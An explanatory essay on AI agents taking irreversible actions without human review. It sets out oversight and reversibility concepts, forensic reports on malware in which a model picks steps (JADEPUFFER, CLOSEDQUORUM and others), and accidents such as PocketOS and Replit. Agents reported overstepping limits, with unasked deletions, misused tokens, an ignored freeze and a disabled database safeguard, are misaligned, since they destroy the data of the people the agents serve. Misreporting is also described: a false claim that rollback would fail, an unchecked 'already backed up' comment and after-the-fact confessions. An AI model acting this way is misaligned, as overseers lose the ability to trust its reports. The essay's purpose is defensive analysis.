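# AI Models That Take Irreversible Actions Without Human Review

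## What it means to let a model decide without a human check

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, it changes nothing in the world unless a person reads its answer and acts on it. This changes when someone connects the model's output to software that can act, so that a few generated words delete a file, send an email or move money. Many organisations now do this, and some let the action go ahead before any person has looked at the model's answer. The resulting mistakes are often easy to fix, but some cannot be undone.

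The cases range from malware that lets a model choose its next action to accidents, such as an agent deleting data at the software company PocketOS. They all work in much the same way, which is easiest to follow in a routine example.

### A nightly clean-up job

An architecture practice might keep its drawings, letters and contracts on a shared drive that keeps filling up. To clear space, someone there could write a small pipeline, a chain of automated steps in which the output of one step starts the next. At two every morning, a scheduled program lists the files that nobody has opened for a year, with the name, folder, size and opening lines of each. It sends the list to a language model with an instruction to mark whatever the practice no longer needs. The model returns one line per file, ending in "keep" or "delete", which does not yet change anything on the drive. A second program then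 reads the lines and, for every "delete", sends a command to the storage system, which removes the file. Finally, the program logs the time, the file and the model's answer.

The decision step is the point where a model's judgment selects the action. In the clean-up job, it comes when the model writes "keep" or "delete" beside a file name. The word is only text until other software turns it into a command, so an engineer can put something in between. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system that uses this gap. The model proposes an action, and the host application, the program in which the model runs, authorises it or doesn't. The paper also calls for a thorough log, since without one the operator may never find out which command did the damage, though a log can't restore a deleted file.

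The job described so far calls the model once a night. An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into planning, acting and observing the result. A surrounding program, called a harness, translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into text. An agent version of the clean-up job might start with only the instruction "free up 200 gigabytes". It would look around the drive, delete a folder, check the free space and carry on. This process would involve many decision steps, and nobody would have fixed beforehand where they occur. Reid and colleagues would not count the one-call version as an agent, but its mistaken deletions are just as irreversible.

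A human checkpoint is a point where a person must approve an action before it takes effect. In the clean-up job, it would naturally go between the model's answer and the delete command. The list would wait until nine, when the office manager would read it, strike out a few lines and press a button to approve the rest. The practice could require approval for each file or only for certain folders. Removing the checkpoint takes only a pause out of the code, but it changes when anyone can first notice a mistake. If the model marks "lease_old_scan.pdf" for deletion and that file is the only copy of the signed lease, a manager reviewing the list might catch the mistake that morning, whereas without a review it may go unnoticed until somebody needs the lease two years later.

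### Judgment calls, fixed rules and advice

Computers have deleted files unattended for decades, mostly by following fixed rules such as "remove anything in the temporary folder that is more than thirty days old." The same input always gives the same action, so whoever wrote the rule could work out what it would do to any file and has, in effect, approved each deletion in advance. A bad rule can still empty a drive, but people can examine it before it runs.

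The instruction "whatever the practice no longer needs" doesn't settle what should happen to the lease scan, so the model has to decide from a file name and a few lines of text. Its decision may also change with small changes in wording, a weakness of language models that Reid and colleagues point out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

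A judgment call is consequential when the instruction leaves the answer open and a wrong answer would make somebody lose something that matters to them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), gives a more detailed set of measures for any delegated task, including how bad failure would be, how uncertain the situation is, how easy the result is to check, and how far it can be undone. The decision about the lease scan is risky on all four of these measures, while the order in which the model lists the files carries little risk.

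*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a real case of the same kind. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a shared body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. They hadn't said which copies to delete, but the agent had to specify them in the command.

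The same mistake has much less effect when a model only advises, because a person still has to carry out the advice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) put this arrangement at the bottom of a five-step scale, where the agent may suggest an action but executes nothing until the user approves. They mainly argue that autonomy is a choice developers make, separate from how capable the model is. The practice could use the same clean-up model, unchanged, to recommend deletions or to make them unattended.

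### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort and expense within the time that matters. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from approval. The designer decides whether a person must approve an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself and on what rolling it back would take in practice. Neither a manager's approval nor rewinding the agent makes a deletion easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which often doesn't revert with it.

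A good backup repairs the destruction caused by deleting or overwriting a file, but it can't undo disclosure. If the job had published old drawings on a public page instead of deleting them, the practice could take the page down, but anyone who had read the drawings would still know what was in them. Recovering a payment or transfer tends to depend on whether the recipient is willing to return it. Promises to third parties can also be hard to take back. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, warns that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. If the job emailed a client to say that the practice had destroyed all its copies of their plans, the client might act on that before anyone noticed the error.

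Each kind has degrees. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, which apply to the clean-up job roughly as follows.

| Class | What recovery takes | In the clean-up job |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Listing the files |
| R1, restorable | Writing the saved earlier state back | Moving a file to a private holding folder |
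| R2, compensable | A further step to an acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Deleting preview images that software can produce again |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a file that survives only in an outside firm's archive |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Deleting the only copy, or sending a confidential file to a stranger |

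On their account, restoring the earlier state exactly requires a complete record of it and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change, so a backup cannot undo a disclosure.

One delete command can therefore fall into several of these classes, depending on the circumstances. If the practice keeps backups for thirty days, the lease is easy to recover during that time but lost afterwards. If the landlord's lawyer wants it this afternoon and the archive firm needs a week to retrieve it, recovery will come too late. Recovery can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi restored old snapshots of files after later, legitimate edits, and in all eight trials the restoration wiped out the later work. These were small staged tests with text files, but the mechanism is general because a snapshot contains no changes made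 after it was taken.

When undoing does work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts its value neatly: reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify nearly a million tool calls, each a single request from an agent to a piece of software. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure is rough because Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and because counting single calls gives extra weight to long runs of routine file edits.

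### Approving, watching and reading the log afterwards

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a person's part in these decisions, but it is imprecise. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where the person had different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest looking at cause and effect instead. Under approval, the process cannot produce its result without the person. Under supervision, the process runs by default, but a person can stop or change it before the result takes effect. Under later review, a person can only adjust what the system does next time.

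The clean-up job fits any of them with a small change. If it deletes nothing until the manager presses a button, that is approval. If it announces its list at nine and deletes the files at noon unless someone objects, that is supervision. If the manager reads the log on Friday, after Tuesday's files are gone, that is review. Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can step in before the action takes effect, however long or short the interval. They give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is present, but the braking is over before anyone could correct it. By the same reasoning, a manager who watches delete commands scroll past at hundreds a second is not supervising them.

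An organisation can use several arrangements at once. IMDA describes Dayos, a software firm that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer later audits a selection of these tickets. An engineer must approve the agent's proposal for another 30%. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos chose these levels of oversight by considering how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic at each step.

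That last consideration pushes a lot of work towards later review. Suppose the clean-up job turns up 3,000 files a night. Checking them at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours, so automating the job might save the practice little or no time. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that nobody can approve each action if decisions must be made faster than a competent person can review them. At night the manager is asleep, so a job that stops at 2 a.m. to ask a question has to wait until morning. When Anthropic's coding agent runs without an interface for reaching a person, the software ends the session after repeated blocked actions.

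People also tire of being asked for approval. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some of that increase may come from users getting round to changing a default setting. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them seem to have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it worked.

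Official advice tends to favour human approval for high-stakes actions. IMDA wants a human checkpoint before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. Guidance reported by Cybersecurity Dive also calls for human approval where errors could do serious harm, such as when deleting critical records, and advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

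### Where a safeguard can sit

If the practice still decides to let the job run mostly or entirely unattended, it can protect the lease in four ways. It can try to improve the model's judgment, since a better model or a better instruction might lead it to keep the file, or to ask for help when the file name is ambiguous. It can add a gate, which is a mechanism outside the acting model that allows, blocks or holds an action before it runs. This could be a few lines of code that refuse any deletion in the contracts folder, or a second model that reads each command. The practice can also have a person check every file, or only the files that the gate holds back. Finally, it can make deletions reversible by having the delete command move files into a holding folder for ninety days before they are erased.

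## Forensic reports: malware that lets a model choose its next action

Malware is software written to rob or harm the owners of the computers it runs on. Usually a programmer fixes its steps in advance, or a person controls it remotely. Since 2025, researchers have described several attacks in which a language model chooses some of the steps. These are the clearest cases of a model's decisions having irreversible effects without human review, because the attacker doesn't want a human checkpoint and the victim doesn't know there is anything to approve.

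### Theft, encryption or destruction

In August 2025 the security company ESET found a program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, and it had a language model write its code while it ran. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It was a prototype from New York University, whose researchers had uploaded it during testing. ESET's analysts could take the program apart but could not tell from it who had made it or why. The same limit applies to the later cases, where nobody has come forward to explain.

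In *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the prototype lists the files on an infected machine and prompts the model to identify which look sensitive. The model then chooses one or more of three actions for those files: copying them to the attacker's server, encrypting them, or overwriting them so that nobody can recover them. The model writes the code for the chosen action, the program runs it immediately, and the model composes a ransom note. The researchers fixed the order of the stages and the three available actions, but the model decided which files to attack and whether the owner would have any chance of recovering them.

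The researchers tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller (a computer that runs machinery). Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive ones they had planted. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, took turns making the decisions. Both are now more than a year old.

The models chose the action that the researchers expected in every run but one, when the smaller model picked both theft and encryption for a server. These choices were fairly easy. The researchers expected one answer for each type of machine, so the models were repeatedly answering the same three questions, and machine names like "PC-JANE" and "web-prod-02" revealed the type. The models had more difficulty picking out the files that mattered.

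| Machine | Expected action | Planted files found (smaller / larger model) | Listed files the action reached (smaller / larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Theft | 78% / 83% | 86% / 91% |
| Company server | Encryption | 72% / 78% | 90% / 98% |
| Industrial controller | Destruction | 38% / 48% | 93% / 100% |

The controller row is worrying because the models chose the most permanent action there, and carried it out very reliably, even though they were worst at telling which of the controller's files were important. Raz and colleagues think the models were less familiar with such machines. A controller's important files are often settings that keep equipment running, and nothing about them looks private. The last column counts every file on the model's list, including any listed by mistake, so a high figure doesn't mean the model acted on the right files.

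A model that chooses to encrypt files could still destroy them by accident. The smaller model wrote the encryption method correctly in only one of the eight runs where its code worked. An attacker could adjust the decryption program to handle most of these errors, but Raz and colleagues warn that in rare cases an error might make the files unrecoverable.

The models also refused some requests. The larger one often wouldn't write code to open private files and print their contents, and this step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of its runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model succeeded in at least 90%. Some requests to destroy files were also refused, but the program repeated them, and the larger model eventually produced working destruction code in all of its controller runs.

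In a run that Raz and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model refused to read the files because doing so would expose private data. The program skipped that step and encrypted all nine files on its list. The refusal only made the ransom note less personal. Each request contained one small task that looked like ordinary work, so none of them revealed the overall plan to the model.

### Attacks on real targets

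Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Russian government had used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against targets in Ukraine. The team said it was the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator while it asked a model to write short commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents, and then ran them. Its developers had already decided what to look for, so the model only worked out how to collect it. That left little room for a disastrous misjudgment, although nobody could undo the theft once the documents had left the machine.

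A model seems to have controlled much more of an attack that the cloud security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware and uses the paper's title as the name for the operator behind it. The agent broke into a server open to the internet, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server belonging to a business. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, the settings that a company's programs rely on to work together. It deleted the originals and their history and left a ransom demand.

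The agent had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never stored it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't get the records back even by paying. Without the key, the victim needed their own backup. Clark's conclusion assumes that nobody kept a transcript of the agent's session. An agent normally reads the output of its own commands, so the key may have survived for a while in a transcript.

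The agent then began deleting whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data was "already backed up" to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that the agent had copied anything there. The comment might record an earlier step that had failed or something the operator had told the agent, or it might have no basis. Under any of these explanations, the agent deleted the databases without checking that the backup existed.

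One of the deletions failed at first because a safeguard built into the database software protected records that depended on each other. The agent's next command switched the safeguard off, deleted the database and switched the safeguard back on. Clark presents this as a sign of skill, since the agent had to work out why the deletion had failed.

It is less clear what the operator had decided beforehand. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* reports that Sysdig confirmed to the press that a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and provided the servers. The agent appears to have chosen the individual steps, how to respond to errors and which databases to delete. But Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. The operator may have ordered it to delete databases, or only told it to make the victim pay.

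### How much of JADEPUFFER was autonomous

Clark couldn't observe the model directly, so the evidence for autonomy comes from the commands it sent and their timing. The commands were full of comments explaining their purpose, which people rarely bother to write in code they will use once. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could still have been pasting it in. The speed is harder to explain if a person was doing so. After a failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that addressed the actual cause. It sent more than 600 different pieces of code. A person could hardly have studied each one at that pace, but might well have checked in occasionally and given the agent a new goal.

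Another clue, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is ambiguous. It is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator might control it. Clark does not decide between these explanations.

Clark also points out that the agent acted on text planted on the machine, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text is one sign that the first server was probably a decoy, a machine that researchers put online to attract attackers. Clark never says so, but does mention that a stolen file ended up "inside the jail", which suggests a closed-off environment, and that the system logged the file as a captured artifact. Later in July, after Sysdig had published its report, the operator got back into the same server through the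 same weakness. A company would be unlikely to leave its own server exposed like that.

If the first server was a decoy, part of the evidence would be stronger, because that would explain how Sysdig could record the agent's commands so completely. It would also mean that the agent did no real damage there and that all the harm happened on the database server, which Clark describes as a real production system. Sysdig pieced together the events on the database server from material it had captured on the first server. The figure of 1,342 records also appears in the agent's ransom note, and Clark quotes no victim to confirm it.

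Other security researchers broadly accept that an agent carried out the attack, but several object to calling it fully autonomous. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who complains that second-hand reports overlook the person in charge. Walton thinks this person was an amateur who let a model run without making sure it kept the keys. ZeroFox describes the attack as set up by a human and executed by AI, which fits the evidence better than "fully agentic" does.

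None of this is independent confirmation. Expel and ZeroFox both worked from Sysdig's findings. The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) episode call the case "one of the first" of its kind, but the guests were Clark and a colleague from Sysdig. Sysdig sells tools for detecting intrusions, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as new. The "one of the first" label therefore calls for more caution than the recorded commands and timings, which are specific and would be hard to invent.

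The operator's next attack, later in July, left less to the model. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that it used a finished ransomware program aimed largely at trained AI models and the data behind them. Clark estimates that replacing one such model could cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The ransomware locked its encryption key in a form the operator could open later, so recovery after payment was possible. The agent still had to get the program running. It went through several versions of a script in about five and a half minutes, and the last included a trial run that scanned the files without encrypting them.

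The operator had moved the handling of the key from the model to fixed code. ZeroFox interprets this as learning from the first attack. The change also makes business sense, because ransomware gangs make money only while victims believe that paying will restore their files, so they want damage that only they can reverse. ZeroFox therefore expects established gangs to hold off on fully autonomous attacks until the tools are reliable. It also mentions Sicarii, ransomware with a reported AI-written bug that made recovery impossible even with the attackers' own decryption tool.

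### Four models and a short menu

In September 2026, researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a Windows program designed to collect passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which Talos named CLOSEDQUORUM. The program asks up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) what to do next and carries out the action most of them choose. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that malware of this type normally gets its orders from a server that the attacker runs.

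The program's author had set its goal, the menu of actions and the code that carried them out. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists four actions the models can vote for: stealing data, hiding the program's code inside other software, keeping the program on the machine, and "move", which had no code behind it in the copy that Talos examined. The program could not carry out an action outside the menu, even if a model proposed one.

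DeepSeek's choice wins any tie, so its vote carries more weight than any other model's. When all four models answer, its choice loses only if no other model agrees with it and at least two of the others agree on something else.

Fetterman explains that using four models makes a decision more likely even when one or two fail to respond or refuse to help. The vote isn't meant to make the program more careful, and no single model can block an action by refusing. A company that wanted a second opinion before deleting files would instead need a rule that lets any one model stop the deletion.

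If all the models fail, the program ends up with a word that matches none of its actions, so it sleeps and tries again later. An attacker might want this only to avoid drawing attention with a pointless action, but it is still a safe default, and better than the New York University prototype's.

Talos inferred all this from the program's code. The public copy contained dummy credentials, so Talos never saw a complete vote, and it has not confirmed that anyone has used the program in an attack. It found links between the developer and posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums, which make it less likely that the program is another academic prototype. The code is good evidence of what the program would do with the models' answers, but it can't show what the models would answer or how often they would refuse.

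A related program uses models for a much less dangerous task. Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, describes VOLTA, which steals passwords and wallets and then uses models to rank each victim's most valuable assets. A wrong ranking wastes some of the thief's time, but the theft has already happened by then.

### Reading the pauses in the 3AM attack

A ransomware attack on schools in the UK shows how hard it can be to tell a person's actions from a model's. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report from the security company Bitdefender, Baciu attributes the attack to an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group and argues that a person and a model shared the work.

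The argument depends on the pauses between commands. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker then tried a version with one small change after 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite using a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would probably have needed longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Baciu found the same pattern across nine retries, which came 40 to 101 seconds apart however much the attacker had changed. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task.

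Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model kept trying until it succeeded. The commands also contained mistakes typical of models, such as a request to backup software that didn't match the software's manual. But Bitdefender never got access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text back and forth, and 40 seconds is long enough for that.

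If Baciu is right, the model chose how to carry out each task but not which task came next. In that case, there was something like a human checkpoint between tasks, though the person was trying to make the attack succeed. The encryption program was a separate tool, so its author had already decided how it would lock the files.

Like Sysdig, Talos and Bitdefender sell security products, and each presents its case as a first of some kind. Bitdefender makes the most modest claim, saying only that this is the first such case it has investigated.

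### What carries over to legitimate pipelines

The architecture practice's clean-up job could cause a loss similar to the deleted databases in the JADEPUFFER case. Suppose an agent deletes the scan of the lease and notes in the log that the archive firm has a copy. The agent might have checked for the copy, or it might have relied on an upload that failed without anyone noticing. The note would look the same either way, and an office manager skimming the log would probably find it reassuring. A separate program should confirm that the copy exists and opens before it lets the delete command run.

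Agents in ordinary jobs also try to get past errors, as the agent that switched off the database's protection did. If the storage system blocked the deletion of a locked folder, an agent with permission to change the settings could unlock it. The practice can prevent this by giving the agent an account that can't change those settings.

CLOSEDQUORUM's short menu is a useful idea for honest developers, since a model can't choose an action that the program doesn't offer. But the harm the worst option can do matters more than the number of options. The prototype from New York University had only three, and one was permanent destruction. If the clean-up job offered only "keep", "move to the holding folder" and "ask the manager", a bad choice would usually waste a few minutes of someone's time. Automated gates can impose similar limits from outside the model.

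The clean-up job also needs a rule for when the model gives no usable answer. The program that reads the model's output should delete a file only if it finds the exact word "delete" beside the file's name, and should treat a refusal, an error message or an empty line as "keep". Clearing a full drive can usually wait another night. The default is harder to choose in a pipeline where waiting is also harmful.

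These cases don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The models that chose destruction on the industrial controllers did so because the researchers had offered it as one of three ways to attack, so their choices can't tell us how often an agent would destroy something valuable when asked to free up disk space. The people behind these attacks also wanted the victims to suffer, or at least didn't mind, and had no reason to set up backups or approvals for them. The architecture practice would have a reason to, because it would be losing its own files.

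JADEPUFFER's lost key is a partial exception. If the operator wanted money, as ZeroFox thinks likely, the agent also harmed the operator by destroying the one thing the victim might have paid for. Perhaps nobody told it to keep the key because that seemed too obvious to mention. An agent working for an honest user could make the same kind of mistake.

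## Accident reports: agents that destroyed data during ordinary work

Agents have also destroyed data while working for honest users, often on routine jobs. The best documented case comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

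The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave full control of the account. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

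The volume held the production database that the rental firms depended on. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. When customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

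Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring everything within 30 minutes of finding out. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires or hardware failures, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. The agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

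The 30 minutes began with Cooper's contact with Crane, more than 30 hours after the deletion. The database was recoverable, but the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers.

PocketOS was also lucky, because it hadn't known that the disaster backups existed. Earlier that month, another customer had asked Railway for help after the same kind of deletion in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum. An employee answered that the request caused "an immediate, permanent deletion". Crane's post drew 6.8 million views within days, and it is hard to know whether Railway would have done the same for a less visible customer. Recovery also depends on how the data was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the help PocketOS got. The customer was told that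 the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself and Railway keeps safeguards for that.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model, and complains that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. So a token for managing the live site's domains might also have allowed a program to delete the site's storage.

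Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted on its website, so that customers could change their minds. Deletion requests sent by programs skipped this delay, and the agent happened to delete the volume that way. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers both kinds of deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

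### A freeze, an inbox and 48,000 files

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from requests in plain English. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it had orders to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

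Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He said Replit was starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a different kind of accident, which happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to a real email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real one was much bigger. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the surrounding software has to drop or condense some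 of it. Yue's instruction to wait appears to have been lost this way, and the agent started deleting emails.

Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Mail services usually keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks, so an accident like this may be easy to repair if the owner notices quickly. The accident would have been much worse if the agent had been sending emails.

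The accident involving the most files happened in September 2026, when a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software for analysing stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the most detailed account. The developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, in which 614 apparent folders were links to the developer's working files.

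The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the script didn't recognise the links, so it followed them and deleted the files they led to. It removed roughly 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were the developer's live files. The script also damaged the records of Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents.

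All of this comes from a single Reddit post that the site no longer shows. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses "allegedly" in its headline but reports the deletion as fact in the article. The numbers are specific and the mechanism is plausible, but nobody else seems to have examined the machine. Many Reddit commenters blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

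### The television series that no agent deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the claim came from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* spread the story further, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had treated the agent's role as disputed from the first day.

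The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Its programme director said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

TV4 was investigating a supplier of its own programmes, so its finding isn't independent. But TV4 is a named broadcaster and the competing claims are anonymous, so the case shouldn't count as an agent accident unless better evidence appears. It is still a useful comparison, because someone with access to the only finished copy deleted it and the backup didn't work, and the same weaknesses turn up when an agent deletes data.

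### What the accidents have in common

In several of these cases, the agent treated real data as a spare copy. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident, which Fortune (2026) traces to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another.

| Case | What the agent apparently thought it was deleting | What it deleted |
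|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Storage used only for testing | The live database |
| 48,000 files | An old test copy | The working files that the copy linked to |
| Grigorev | Duplicates left over from the setup | A live website and years of course data |
| Home directory | A temporary backup | The developer's whole home directory |

People make this mistake too, and software often makes it easy, because a link to a folder can look just like a folder. An item called "old copies" on the architecture practice's shared drive could easily be a link to the current drawings. But the agents could have avoided most of these losses by first checking where a folder was actually stored or which database a volume belonged to. These checks take a second or two and don't change any data.

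A wrong guess does harm only if the agent has permission to act on it. At PocketOS, a token meant for web domains could delete storage. At Replit, an agent doing development work could reach the live database. In both cases, a mistake that should have affected only a test environment also affected production because the credentials worked in both.

Backups were often stored where the command that destroyed the originals could destroy them too. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the original data, or at least looked that way to everyone involved. The developer with the 48,000 files had a version history, but the script could reach that as well. Grigorev recovered the course data with help from Amazon's support staff.

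Most of these users had also told the agent not to do what it did. PocketOS's project rules forbade guessing, Lemkin's project was under a freeze, Yue had asked the agent to wait, and the developer had put the original files off limits. The instructions failed in different ways. Yue's probably dropped out of the text the model was working from. The agent in the 48,000-file case may have been trying to follow its instruction, since its script was meant to delete only the copy. It isn't clear why the freeze failed.

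Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and these cases support that. An instruction makes some commands less likely but can't block them. Software limits can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in the mode that should have restricted the agent.

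### Why a confession proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane called this a confession, and the word appeared in many headlines.

The guess may well be right, and the table above relies on it for PocketOS. But a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from its instructions, the record of the session and the user's question. It can't inspect the process that produced the earlier command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to say what will please the user. An angry user who asks what went wrong is likely to get an apology with plausible reasons, whether or not they are true.

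Part of the PocketOS agent's explanation doesn't quite fit the facts. The agent quoted a rule against destructive Git commands as one it had broken, but deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The rule against guessing fits better.

The other agents' explanations are no more reliable. Replit's agent falsely said that a rollback would fail, and nobody can check its claim that it had panicked. When Yue asked whether OpenClaw remembered the instruction to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have agreed without remembering it. If the instruction was no longer in its context when it was deleting emails, it can't have knowingly ignored it.

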